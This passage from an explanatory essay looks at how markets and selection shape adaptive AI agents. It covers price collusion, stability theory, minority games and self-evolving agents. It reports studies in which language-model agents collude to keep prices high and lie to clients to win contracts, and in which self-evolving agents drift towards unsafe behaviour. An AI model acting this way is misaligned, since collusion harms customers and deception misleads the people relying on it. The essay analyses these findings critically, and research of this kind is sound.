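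Penalties have been more reliable. Garra deducted expected damages from the profits of firms that kept prices high. The models were shown only their reduced profits, but prices fell to 8 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the joint-profit level. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied markets where two firms choose how much of several goods to sell and can collude by dividing the goods between them. When a program monitored the market and imposed sanctions from a published list, severe collusion fell from 50 to 5.6 per cent of runs. A written ban without enforcement made no reliable difference.

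In both experiments, the penalties applied from the start. Cahyono (2026) found in *Sticky Collusion* that collusion between language-model agents can continue after the incentive that produced it is gone. Changing the incentive may therefore not reverse what agents have already learned.

A new competitor can also disrupt collusion. Garra added a seller that set random prices around the old competitive level, and the two language models then charged less than the competitive price for the enlarged market. Some of that fall came from ordinary competition. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, analyse what happens if an existing seller stops using its AI agent and sets prices by a no-regret method instead. They assume that the agents' original strategies formed an equilibrium. If the seller that switches had earned no more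 than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most

(ln N + 1)/N

of the highest possible price, where N is the number of sellers. That is about 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred.

In equilibrium, the seller could not have gained by switching, so it still earns only a small share of the possible profit. If its rivals' prices stayed high, a no-regret seller would earn more than that by undercutting them. But prices can stay high if the remaining agents know who has switched and respond by changing their strategies.

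Jason Hartline would instead allow only pricing algorithms with low swap regret, as he explains in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*. His proposed audit estimates a seller's regret from its pricing data, without access to its code. The learner would pass this audit, but the seller that draws prices from a fixed distribution would fail. With the learner charging just under 1, that seller earns 0.37 per round but could have earned nearly 1 by always undercutting slightly.

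Aaron Roth, who worked on the result on prices without threats, doubts that regulators can ban such a simple strategy. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," he told Quanta Magazine, adding that being dumb has not been illegal. Hartline replies that collusion requires at least two sellers, so any one of them must be able to avoid it by its own actions.

An audit also depends on knowing the seller's costs. A seller with no costs that always charges 0.8 may be passing up profitable sales at 0.6. But if the regulator thinks the item might cost 0.7 to supply, the seller's refusal to charge 0.6 looks reasonable. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) reports experiments in which a regulator that knew very little about a seller's costs could fail to detect prices above the competitive level.

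## Why robustness and adaptation pull against each other in complex systems

John Holland, a computer scientist who helped found the study of complex adaptive systems, doubted that such systems ever settle. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (2006), he describes agents that act on if-then rules. Rules that apply at the same time compete by bidding credit they have accumulated, and a winning rule passes credit to the rules whose signals triggered it. Rules that lead to success grow stronger, and new combinations of strong rules replace weak ones. Every agent that improves changes the conditions for the others, so agents rarely reach equilibrium, and steady states are short-lived at best. For the same reason, Holland expected chaos to matter only occasionally, although fixed learning rules can produce it in advertising auctions.

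If Holland is right, a designer cannot treat a mechanism's equilibrium as a forecast of what agents will do. The revelation principle also becomes less useful, because it covers only outcomes that some mechanism reaches in equilibrium. Guarantees based on dominant strategies and the welfare bounds for no-regret learners still hold, because neither depends on agents settling. Holland was also generalising from economies, ecosystems and immune systems, and did not prove a theorem. A designer can write rules under which agents do settle, such as Healy and Mathevet's contractive mechanisms, though the proofs assume fixed preferences.

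A system may settle into a harmful pattern. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes robustness as a return to the current attractor, meaning the pattern a system tends towards, and adaptation as a move to a new one. The two can conflict because whatever restores a system after a harmful disturbance may also undo a helpful one. The pricing programs that went back to high prices after a forced undercut were robust in this sense, at their customers' expense.

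### How strongly the parts can affect one another

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked how large and interconnected a system can become before it stops returning to equilibrium after a small disturbance. *Lecture 4 Stability of large ecological communities* explains how he modelled this. A system has n parts. Any part affects any other with probability C, called the connectance. The strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. Each part would return to equilibrium by itself at a rate d, its damping. When n is large, the system almost certainly returns to equilibrium if

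s√(nC) < d,

and almost certainly does not if the left side is larger. With 100 parts, a connectance of 0.1 and a damping of 1, s must stay below about 0.32. With 200 parts, the limit falls to about 0.22.

The square root appears because the effects are random. About nC other parts act on each part, some pushing it up and others down, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of their number.

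The effects that AI agents in a market have on one another are unlikely to cancel out as much as May's criterion assumes. Suppose 100 agents, each with a damping of 1, all react to one another. If the effects are equally likely to be positive or negative, their strength can reach about 0.1 before the system becomes unstable. If the agents imitate one another, so that each does more when the others do more, all 99 effects on an agent add up, and the limit is about 0.01. Agents that run on the same model may well react alike, so May's criterion could make their market look much more stable than it is.

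If each agent instead does less when the others do more, and all adjust gradually, the system is stable at any strength below 1. But if they all respond fully to what they saw in the last round, they overshoot together and the limit is again about 0.01.

A designer who controls the links can use a stricter test. If the strengths of all the effects on each agent, ignoring their signs, add up to less than that agent's damping, the system returns to equilibrium whatever the pattern of links. For agents that each react to ten others, the limit on strength falls from 0.32 to 0.1. Contractive mechanisms meet a condition of this type.

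May's criterion concerns small disturbances to a system whose links stay the same, but learning changes the links. In *Stability of large complex systems*, Hastings distinguishes resilience to disturbances from structural stability, which means that behaviour stays similar when the system's rules change slightly. Under certain assumptions about how link strength changes with system size, greater complexity increases resilience but reduces structural stability. A large market might then absorb a sudden order easily but behave quite differently after a small update to its agents.

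### As many responses as disturbances

W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, formulated the law of requisite variety, which describes how many responses a regulator needs to keep a system steady. Suppose a platform faces 12 kinds of disturbance and has 4 possible responses, and that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. The platform has to use at least one response against three or more disturbances, so it will get at least three different outcomes. To produce the same outcome every time, it needs at least 12 responses.

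The law supports adaptive rules. If agents keep finding new ways to cheat, a platform with a fixed list of sanctions will eventually face a form of cheating it cannot counter. But agents can also exploit adaptive rules. A seller that lowers its price after a refusal copes better with a fall in demand, but also gives patient buyers a reason to refuse.

Some mechanisms need little variety because the assumption behind Ashby's law does not hold for them. When Ng and Shen's traders handed an exchange to a neutral program, every way of failing to deliver became impossible, so the platform did not need a separate response to each. The law also does not limit how many situations a single strategy can suit, because it is about keeping an outcome constant. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction suits many situations, but the bidder's gain still varies with its rivals' bids.

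### Feedback that moves the problem elsewhere

A regulator with unlimited responses may still react too late. Suppose a platform can handle 1,000 jobs a day and adjusts a fee to keep demand at that level. Each evening it measures how far demand was off target and changes the next day's fee enough to cancel the error. If demand rises by 100 and stays there, the platform is off target for only one day. If demand without fee changes would alternate daily between 100 too high and 100 too low, each correction takes effect just as demand reverses, and the errors grow from 100 to 200.

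The table shows the errors for three regular cycles in demand, as a percentage of the errors under a constant fee.

| Share of each error that the platform corrects | 60-day cycle | 6-day cycle | 2-day cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 21% | 115% | 133% |
| All | 10% | 100% | 200% |
| One and a half times | 7% | 76% | 400% |

Stronger correction suppresses slow changes better and makes the fastest ones worse. The engineer Hendrik Bode discovered the general trade-off in the 1940s. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, where a cycle of P days has a frequency of 2π/P. For every row of the table,

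∫ ln S(ω) dω, from ω = 0 to ω = π, equals 0.

The logarithm of the amplification factor is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces a disturbance and positive where feedback enlarges it, and the total across frequencies is zero. Other fixed linear rules that react only to past errors can make this total higher but never lower. No such rule can therefore reduce the variance of purely random demand, and correcting each error in full would double it.

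*An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* calls this "conservation of robustness" and finds the same pattern in a model of how feedback controls the number of cells in a tissue. In that model, stronger feedback makes slow fluctuations smaller but medium-speed ones larger.

Moving fragility can still be worthwhile. *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* explains that engineers try to shift it to more reliable parts of a system, or to results where errors do less harm. For example, a platform whose customers care only about weekly totals could accept larger daily swings.

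Bode's law assumes that the platform learns about a disturbance only from its effects. If agents reported each day's demand the night before, the platform could set the right fee in advance and avoid the trade-off. Honest reports would make the system more robust, so incentive compatibility and stability can support each other. The law also treats disturbances as given, but an agent that profits from confusion could learn which fluctuations the platform amplifies and produce those.

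In *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, Csete and Doyle (2002) argue more broadly that organisms and advanced technology have both evolved layers of feedback that protect them against uncertain conditions. The resulting complexity stays largely hidden in normal operation and becomes obvious only in rare cascading failures. Engineers describe such systems as "robust yet fragile". Bode's law establishes a trade-off of this kind for linear feedback, but not for every complex system. A market's stability under familiar shocks is weak evidence that it will stay stable under unfamiliar ones.

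### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Agents that adapt to one another can create disturbances without any outside cause. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) illustrates this with the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them come. They know past attendance but cannot consult one another. A forecast that they all share will be wrong, because if they all expect 40 people, they all go, and if they all expect 80, nobody does.

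Arthur gave each simulated customer several ways to predict attendance, such as last week's figure, the average of the last four weeks or the figure from five weeks ago. Each customer used whichever predictor had been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60. Of the predictors in use, about 40 per cent forecast more than 60 people and 60 per cent forecast fewer, but the predictors in each group kept changing. Arthur compared this to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go.

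The balance corrects itself. If 70 per cent of customers expected a crowd several weeks in a row, only 30 would come each week. Predictors that gave figures near 30 would then look accurate, and more customers would start to go. Regular cycles disappear similarly, because customers who notice that the bar fills up every third week stay at home that week.

Customers can produce an average attendance of 60 without learning anything. Challet, Marsili and Ottino point out in *Shedding light on El Farol* that a predictor chosen at random from all possible ones would forecast attendance below capacity about 60 per cent of the time, so customers who followed such predictors would fill the bar to capacity on average. The test of coordination is how much attendance varies from week to week. If each customer went with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be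 about 5. In some simulations by Challet and colleagues, adaptive customers did worse than customers who chose at random.

Other ways of learning can stabilize the system. *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited* analyses customers who repeat choices that have worked well for them before. They eventually divide into a group that always goes and a group that almost never does. Attendance is then steady, but a newcomer who would enjoy the bar more than the regulars cannot easily join them.

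### How the diversity of strategies changes the swings

Challet and Zhang present a minimal version of the problem in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. In their minority game, an odd number of agents choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win.

In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo gave each agent two randomly chosen strategies. A strategy is a table that lists which side to choose next after each possible sequence of winning sides in the last m rounds. Agents use whichever of their two strategies would have won more often so far. With m = 2 there are 4 sequences and only 16 possible strategies, so among 101 agents many hold the same ones. With m = 3 there are 256 possible strategies.

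When memory is short, the agents move in crowds. Suppose a certain sequence comes up for the first time. The agents split roughly evenly, and side A happens to win. Every strategy that picked A gains a point. When the same sequence returns, any agent with at least one strategy that picks A now prefers to use it. Only a quarter of the agents have two strategies that both pick B, so about 76 of the 101 agents crowd onto A and lose. The strategies that picked B then gain a point, the scores are level again, and the process starts over.

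These surges grow in proportion to the number of agents, whereas the swings under random choice grow only with its square root. With 101 agents, a surge puts A about 25 above an even split, compared with about 5 for a typical random swing. When agents have longer memories, fewer of them hold similar strategies, and the swings shrink. For 101 agents, the swings were smallest at m = 6, where the agents coordinated better than by chance. With still longer memories, the swings rose back towards the random level.

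The outcome depends on the ratio of 2ᵐ, the number of sequences the agents can tell apart, to the number of agents. Savit and colleagues found that the swings were smallest when this ratio was about 0.5. According to *Percolation and depinning transitions in cut-and-paste models of adaptation*, agents with two strategies each would do better not to adapt if the ratio is below about 0.21. With 101 agents, the ratio is that low when they remember four rounds or fewer. A market can therefore get worse just because more agents join, even if no agent's strategies change.

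The crowded game is efficient in one sense that economists use. Savit and colleagues found that agents who remembered the last m results could not use them to predict the next winner, because competition had already removed any predictive information from those results. No agent won more than half the time. Yet far fewer agents won in total than if everyone had chosen at random, so a market without predictable profits does not necessarily serve its participants well.

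Agents can also differ in how strongly they prefer one of their strategies at the start. *Dynamical Mechanisms in Multi-agent Systems* shows that these differences make the swings smaller in crowded games, because fewer agents switch at the same time. The differences have no effect in games where the agents' strategies are already diverse enough.

### Language models competing for places

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) ran the minority game with 11 agents, some on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Agents gained 1 for winning a round and lost 1 otherwise. The last column gives the variance of the swings, scaled so that independent coin flips would give 1.

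| Agents on the stronger model | Their lead over the others, per round | Variance of the swings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 1.00 |
| 1 | +0.11 | 0.89 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.33 | 1.60 |
| 11 | n/a | 2.59 |

A simple model shows why the stronger agents' lead might disappear as their share of the population grows. After any given history, the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, each choosing it with a probability of about 0.54. A stronger agent that notices this picks the other side with a probability of about 0.74. Each weaker agent therefore adds 0.08 on average to the first side's margin over the other, and each stronger agent subtracts 0.47. These effects cancel out when stronger agents make up about 14 per cent of the total. Above that share, the side that the stronger agents favour is, on average, the more crowded one.

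The measured lead disappeared at about 13 per cent, but the evidence is weak. Each row of the table comes from two or three runs, and the lead of the single stronger agent was smaller than its standard error. The loss with six stronger agents is easier to explain, because six out of 11 are a majority whenever they act alike. Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number that it could use to vary its choice. In two of the three mixes with more than one stronger agent, the stronger agents' choices became less alike, but their lead did not return. In theory, agents must randomise more as their model becomes more common, and a fixed amount of randomness only delays the reversal.

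Diversity among models does not always help. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents running on small, old language models competed for between one and six places. Agents that ran on different models and learned from experience almost never exceeded the capacity when places were plentiful, but they exceeded it more often than a simple baseline when there were places for fewer than about half of them.

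Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should all run the same cheap software, but the results support well-calibrated randomness rather than uniformity. The agents in the baseline chose independently at random, with a probability set to match the number of places. Identical models that learned from experience did worst when places were scarce. An agent could randomise like the baseline only if somebody told it the capacity and the number of competitors.

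Larger models may not solve the problem. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language models coordinated no better than people or simple baselines. Johnson reports that more capable models did worse in those experiments. However, Chong and colleagues note that the prompts also differed and that each group had only three or four agents.

### Designing institutions for agents that keep adapting

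The bar's owner could remove the need for forecasts by auctioning 59 tickets a week, with every winner paying the 60th-highest bid. If each customer wants only one ticket, bidding what it is worth to them is a dominant strategy. Attendance would then be 59 whenever at least that many people wanted to go, and newcomers who valued the evening highly could get in. Arthur's problem is hard partly because the owner does nothing to influence attendance. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) lets the venue offer incentives.

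In *A complexity perspective on institutional design* (2012), the political scientist Scott Page accepts that institutions become harder to design as people adapt faster, differ more and depend more on one another, because the designer has to foresee how their behaviour will add up. He argues that the original framework of mechanism design still contains ideas for building institutions that are both robust and adaptive, although the field's focus on equilibria may make it look unsuited to such conditions.

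The framework leaves room for this because equilibrium is only one possible assumption about which messages agents will send. Cabrales and Serrano replaced it with an assumption about how agents revise their messages, and could still determine which goals a designer can achieve. The difficulty is finding an assumption that stays true when the agents change.

*Emergent Engineering* (Krakauer, 2019) suggests that designers should shape the incentives under which agents adapt, accept that individual agents will often make mistakes, and aim for an acceptable range of outcomes instead of one optimum. Krakauer cites auctions as a success because they let bidders decide what things are worth. He also advises letting errors average out, but this works only if the errors are largely independent. A hundred agents running on one model may all make the same mistake, as the crowds in the minority game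 do.

Holland thought that small interventions at certain "lever points" could have large and lasting effects, as a vaccine does in the immune system, but he knew of no theory for finding these points. He recommended exploring complex systems with computer models, which show what could happen rather than what will. A platform could test a new rule on simulated agents, including copies of a single model, before using it with real ones.

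This kind of uncertainty does not rule out comparing policies by their results. Durlauf (2012), in *Complexity, economics, and public policy*, argues that complexity theory complements standard economic analysis and restricts such comparisons less than Hayek suggested. But the comparison has to include more than averages, because two rules may both bring an average of 60 people a week to the bar even though attendance under one of them alternates between 20 and 100.

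## What happens when a market selects among language-model agents

A market can change how its agents behave even if none of them responds to incentives. It only has to keep the agents that make money and replace those that lose it with altered copies of the survivors. This is natural selection, and it can happen wherever agents differ, copies resemble their originals, and the differences affect which agents survive.

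### A market that charges by the token

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question involving products of five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model write a variation of that survivor's prompt. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan.

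In one version of the market, each wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 for every token they wrote (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). A neutral version had no payments, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

| Market | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
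|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

With the fine, an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. The first agents lost 215 a round on average, and the last ones gained 70. With the token charge, an agent had to use no more than 100 tokens to break even. The average agent was still losing 60 a round at the end, so selection was still incomplete.

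In the neutral market, where prompts were rewritten without selection, accuracy rose to 67 per cent, perhaps because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, this rise could also be due to chance. Final accuracy in each of the other two markets differed significantly from that in the neutral one, so selection did affect accuracy, but some of the rise from 37 to 94 per cent may come from the rewriting. The higher token use in the market with fines was not significantly different from the neutral level.

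The prompts show what the markets favoured. Late prompts in the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations", while those in the market with token charges included "You are a silent calculator". The token charge also removed most of the variety among agents. In eight of the ten runs with this charge, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral market. Such uniform populations are more likely to make the same mistakes at the same time, like the crowds in the minority game.

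### Why truthful rules do not prevent this

Accuracy collapsed under the token charge because agents that used fewer tokens also tended to be less accurate. Language models do better at arithmetic when they write out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was about as strong in the neutral market, so it comes from the model rather than from selection.

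A formula due to the geneticist George Price describes the effect. Let w be the number of copies of an agent in the next generation (counting the agent itself if it survives), and z any trait. If copies are exact, the average of z changes by

Cov(w, z)/w̄,

where w̄ is the average of w. A trait therefore changes whenever it is correlated with survival, whether or not the rules mention it. Suppose half the agents use 50 tokens and get 10 per cent of answers right, and the other half use 450 tokens and get 90 per cent right. Under the token charge, the first kind gains 50 a round and the second loses 350, so the second kind goes bankrupt in three rounds. If copies of the first kind replace it, w is 2 for the first kind and 0 for the second, the covariance is −40 percentage points, and average accuracy falls from 50 to 10 per cent.

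A market can select for careless agents even when its mechanism is incentive compatible. Incentive compatibility concerns what one agent of a given type would earn from different reports or actions, whereas selection depends on how much different types earn. Suppose a client auctions each job to the lowest bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid, so that bidding one's true cost is a dominant strategy. If careful agents have a cost of 8 and careless ones a cost of 3, and the client can't tell their work apart, the careless agents win every job. If the careful agents then run out of money, only careless ones will remain, even though every agent bid its true cost.

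The obvious remedy is to put a price on the missing trait. Suppose the arithmetic market paid 500 per answer and applied both the fine and the token charge. An agent with 94 per cent accuracy that used 443 tokens would gain 27 a round, and one with 10 per cent accuracy that used 160 tokens would lose 110. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing such a mixture. But a designer has to know which traits matter and be able to measure them. In this case, researchers already knew about the link between accuracy and written reasoning.

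### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Agents can also change by revising themselves after a success or failure. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would need 21 days, and the other would charge at least $6,500, so both have a reason to lie. GPT-4o plays the client and receives only the bidders' statements. A second copy of GPT-4o also receives the facts and counts false claims. Human reviewers mostly agreed with its judgments in a sample of 50 sessions.

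After a session, the agent reflected on how it had done and rewrote its strategy once. The table shows the results for agents whose instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Sessions with a false claim, before and after | Turns with a false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% and 44% | 88% and 94% | 52% and 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% and 20% | 84% and 92% | 40% and 60% |
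| Kimi K2 | 2% and 32% | 88% and 92% | 44% and 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% and 48% | 94% and 98% | 64% and 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% and 40% | 86% and 90% | 36% and 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% and 36% | 90% and 96% | 54% and 70% |

After revision, all six models won more often and spread their false claims over more turns, but they were already lying in at least 84 per cent of sessions beforehand, so revision did not create the deception. The increase in wins is hard to interpret because the "before" figures are the same as those from a separate test in which each bidder sent a single message. In most of those sessions neither bidder won, whereas one bidder always won when they debated over several turns. If the revised agents competed over several turns, the change of format could explain part of the increase.

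Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, a few individuals that do something else fare worse and die out. Showing this would require putting a few honest agents among many deceptive ones and following their numbers over generations. Their experiment had only one revision and no population in which strategies could spread.

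It also doesn't show that honest strategies fail. In a smaller test, agents told to win honestly often won, and Gemini won every time. But Gemini and Kimi still made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without that guidance, so the test compared different patterns of lying.

The client's inability to check anything matters even more. Suppose a contract is worth 10 to the winner, an honest bidder wins 40 per cent of the time, and a liar wins 80 per cent. On average, the liar earns 8 and the honest bidder earns 4. If the client fines each liar it catches 20, honesty becomes more profitable once it catches just over a quarter of them. A market that selected for profit would then favour honest bidders.

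### Markets that select for useful work

Selection can also improve a population. In Qi and colleagues' market, agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task, and the winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step. The agent that takes the last step collects the reward. Money therefore flows back to agents whose work is useful to others, without the calculation of each agent's contribution that difference rewards require. Agents also pay rent, so idle ones eventually go bankrupt.

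Although no agent chooses its bid, Qi and colleagues prove that selection pushes bids towards the true value of each step. Suppose an agent's work lets it collect 10 from the next agent. If its bid is 12, it loses 2 every time it wins and goes bankrupt. If its bid is 6, it makes a profit, but a newcomer as good as it will enter with a slightly higher bid and take its place. In the long run, the highest surviving bid b satisfies

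V − ε ≤ b ≤ V,

where V is what the step is worth to the best available agent and ε is the largest margin by which newcomers outbid their rivals. Bankruptcy does here what the payment rule does in a second-price auction.

The proof assumes that the same situations keep recurring, that good newcomers keep arriving, and that an agent's average earnings in each situation stay the same. The last assumption is doubtful while the population is changing, since an agent's earnings depend on what later agents bid. Agents can also form a cartel and pay one another inflated prices. These payments cancel out within the group, so the cartel survives as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders.

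The experimental results are promising but uneven. On a set of competition mathematics problems, agents restricted to short outputs improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent correct in the best run. The market averaged 43.9 per cent over several runs, less than the 51.9 per cent scored by a single unrestricted agent on the same model. On questions about company finances, the market averaged 52.5 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for a single agent. That average fell to 33.5 per cent when the researchers stopped copying successful agents, and to 26 per cent when they stopped replacing failed agents with corrected versions. Removing the auction lowered it only to 48 per cent, so selection seems to have contributed more than bidding. These tasks had graded answers, so the market could pay agents for what its designers wanted.

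An agent whose bid equals the value of a step makes no profit. That doesn't matter when one laboratory owns all the agents, but independent owners would have no reason to take part. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* therefore studies markets where competing agents are similar but not identical, so the best one can bid below its value and still win.

Too little competition is also a problem. In one simulated market, agents translated texts in stages, each buying the text from the agent before it. The right to translate from Spanish into English was worth about $0.88, but if only one agent could do it, that agent could buy the text for almost nothing. The agent that had translated the text into Spanish then couldn't cover its costs and went bankrupt. This left the agent before it without a buyer, and the failure spread back along the chain.

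A second-price auction did not solve this. The lone buyer bid truthfully but paid nothing, so the seller got nothing unless the platform paid the missing $0.88. As in trade between one buyer and one seller, truthful bidding required a subsidy. The agents were programmed to bid truthfully in these auctions, so the experiment did not test whether they would have chosen to. With four slightly different agents competing at each stage, the chain worked even in first-price auctions, which need no subsidy.

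In a more realistic test, agents with access to different collections of documents sold information to an agent that wrote the final answer. The market answered 73.4 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 48.4 per cent for a single agent using the same model and 78.8 per cent for one using a much stronger model at about ten times the cost. The market's success depended on a learning rule that lowered an agent's bids after a win and raised them after a loss. When the agents instead learned by PPO, whose updates can lower bids when competition increases, the market scored only 40 per cent.

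### Selection when cooperation is costly

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Defecting is a dominant strategy, so selection should remove cooperators. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether additional rules can reverse this. They instructed six models to each maximise their own points and had them play four games of this type in every combination.

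One such rule adds a mediator that players may ask to act for them. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate to it and defects if only one does. If the other player delegates, a player earns 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting on its own. If the other player does not delegate, delegating and defecting earn the same. Delegating is therefore never worse than any other choice and sometimes better. Under another rule, players can sign contracts that make defectors compensate the others. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

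Tewolde and colleagues then calculated the effect of selection using replicator dynamics. They started with equal shares of the six models, then repeatedly increased the share of models that earned more than average and reduced the share of those that earned less. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average payoff with equal shares | Average payoff after selection |
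|---|---|---|
| No additional rules | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without additional rules, GPT-4o cooperated most and dropped out of the population. With a mediator, it often failed to delegate when it should have, and selection again worked against it. Selection reduced cooperation without the additional rules but made it almost complete with a mediator, because the rules changed which behaviour was profitable.

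Changing players' partners and showing them each partner's past behaviour was less effective, with average payoffs of 0.32 at best. This rule does not produce separate results for each pairing of models, so the selection calculation could not be applied to it.

The calculation involved only six fixed models, with no mutation and no newcomers that had learned to exploit a particular contract or mediator. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under all these rules, so a market that starts with mostly uncooperative agents might not reach the good outcome.

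### A claimed impossibility theorem

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim to have proved that a society of AI agents cannot simultaneously keep improving itself, remain completely isolated from people and preserve its original safety. In the recent literature, this comes closest to a theorem that adaptation and stability cannot be combined, although its third property is isolation, not incentive compatibility.

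Their argument starts with an ideal distribution π of outputs, which gives each possible output the probability it should have by human standards of safety. If Pₜ is the distribution of what the society actually produces in round t, they measure the loss of safety by the divergence

D(π‖Pₜ) = Σ π(z) log(π(z)/Pₜ(z)),

where the sum runs over all outputs z. It is zero if the two distributions match, and large if the society rarely produces outputs that the ideal calls for. Isolation means that the society's next state depends only on its current state Θₜ and on chance. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then implies that the society cannot gain information about π:

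I(π; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π; Θₜ).

The rest of the argument concerns rare behaviour, which can be missing from the training data by chance. In each round, the agents train on N of their own outputs, and a behaviour with probability p is missing from them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If N is 1,000 and p is 1 in 1,000, that probability is about 37 per cent. Wang and colleagues assume that when a behaviour and everything similar to it are missing, training makes the behaviour less likely. Under this assumption, rare kinds of safe behaviour gradually disappear and the divergence grows.

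This does not prove that the combination is impossible, because the inequality allows information to stay constant as well as fall. A society could keep a frozen copy of a safety checker from before its isolation and use it to filter its training data. The society would still be isolated and able to learn, but it would lose none of the information in the checker. Information is also not the same as safety, because agents can know a rule and break it.

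The proof assumes that rare behaviour decays, which matters only once some safe behaviour is so rare that it often drops out of the sample. The proof doesn't show that a society must reach that point, and the paper's corollary is only that isolated evolution "typically" reduces safety. The agents in the model also train only on their latest outputs. If they mixed in examples saved from before their isolation, rare behaviour would stay in the training data.

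A better argument for part of the conclusion relies on chance. If agents only imitate a random sample of their own outputs, some kinds of output disappear in each round and never return. Similarly, in the neutral market that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, random replacement left an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages after 25 rounds. But this loss of variety need not make the outputs less safe. If 95 per cent of outputs are safe at the start and imitation favours neither kind, there is a 95 per cent chance that the unsafe outputs eventually vanish. The divergence could grow even then, because it also increases when a society gives one safe answer where the ideal distribution has many.

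The paper's main real-world example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which it treats as a closed system. However, *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that people could post as any agent on the site, and that several of its most widely shared posts came from human marketing accounts or never existed. *Form Without Function* (2026) finds that changes to the agents' instructions altered their behaviour overnight, which suggests much of the apparent evolution came from outside the system.

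Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled test with Qwen3-8B, a small model. Over 20 rounds of training on self-generated questions, the average harmfulness of its answers to malicious requests rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and the model became less truthful. This shows that safety can decline in an isolated system. The test included no system with a frozen checker or saved examples, so it cannot show that decline is unavoidable.

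*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports that agents became less safe, even when they learned only from harmless tasks. Adding examples of refusals helped but made the agents refuse too much. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites an agent that taught itself to operate a computer, and whose rate of unsafe actions on one test rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. But the survey leaves open whether a system can stay safe while it changes without human input. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise describes drift as a possible result of poor selection criteria, and does not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

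*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) is more precise about what might be impossible. It studies a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself. To limit the total risk over an unlimited number of changes, the chance of accepting a dangerous one must fall quickly. For example, a chance of 0.01/n² at step n adds up to less than 2 per cent over all steps. Under such limits, a gate that classifies changes by statistical patterns can accept very few useful ones, while a gate that verifies each change can keep accepting them at a steady rate. The result in this model depends on the quality of the check, and an isolated system could still use a good verifier.

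Wang and colleagues recommend giving up isolation, for instance by adding an outside checker, regularly returning to an earlier version or mixing in new outside data. Most markets would lose little by this, since their customers are outsiders who already judge the agents' work. But customers' payments protect only the qualities they can check.
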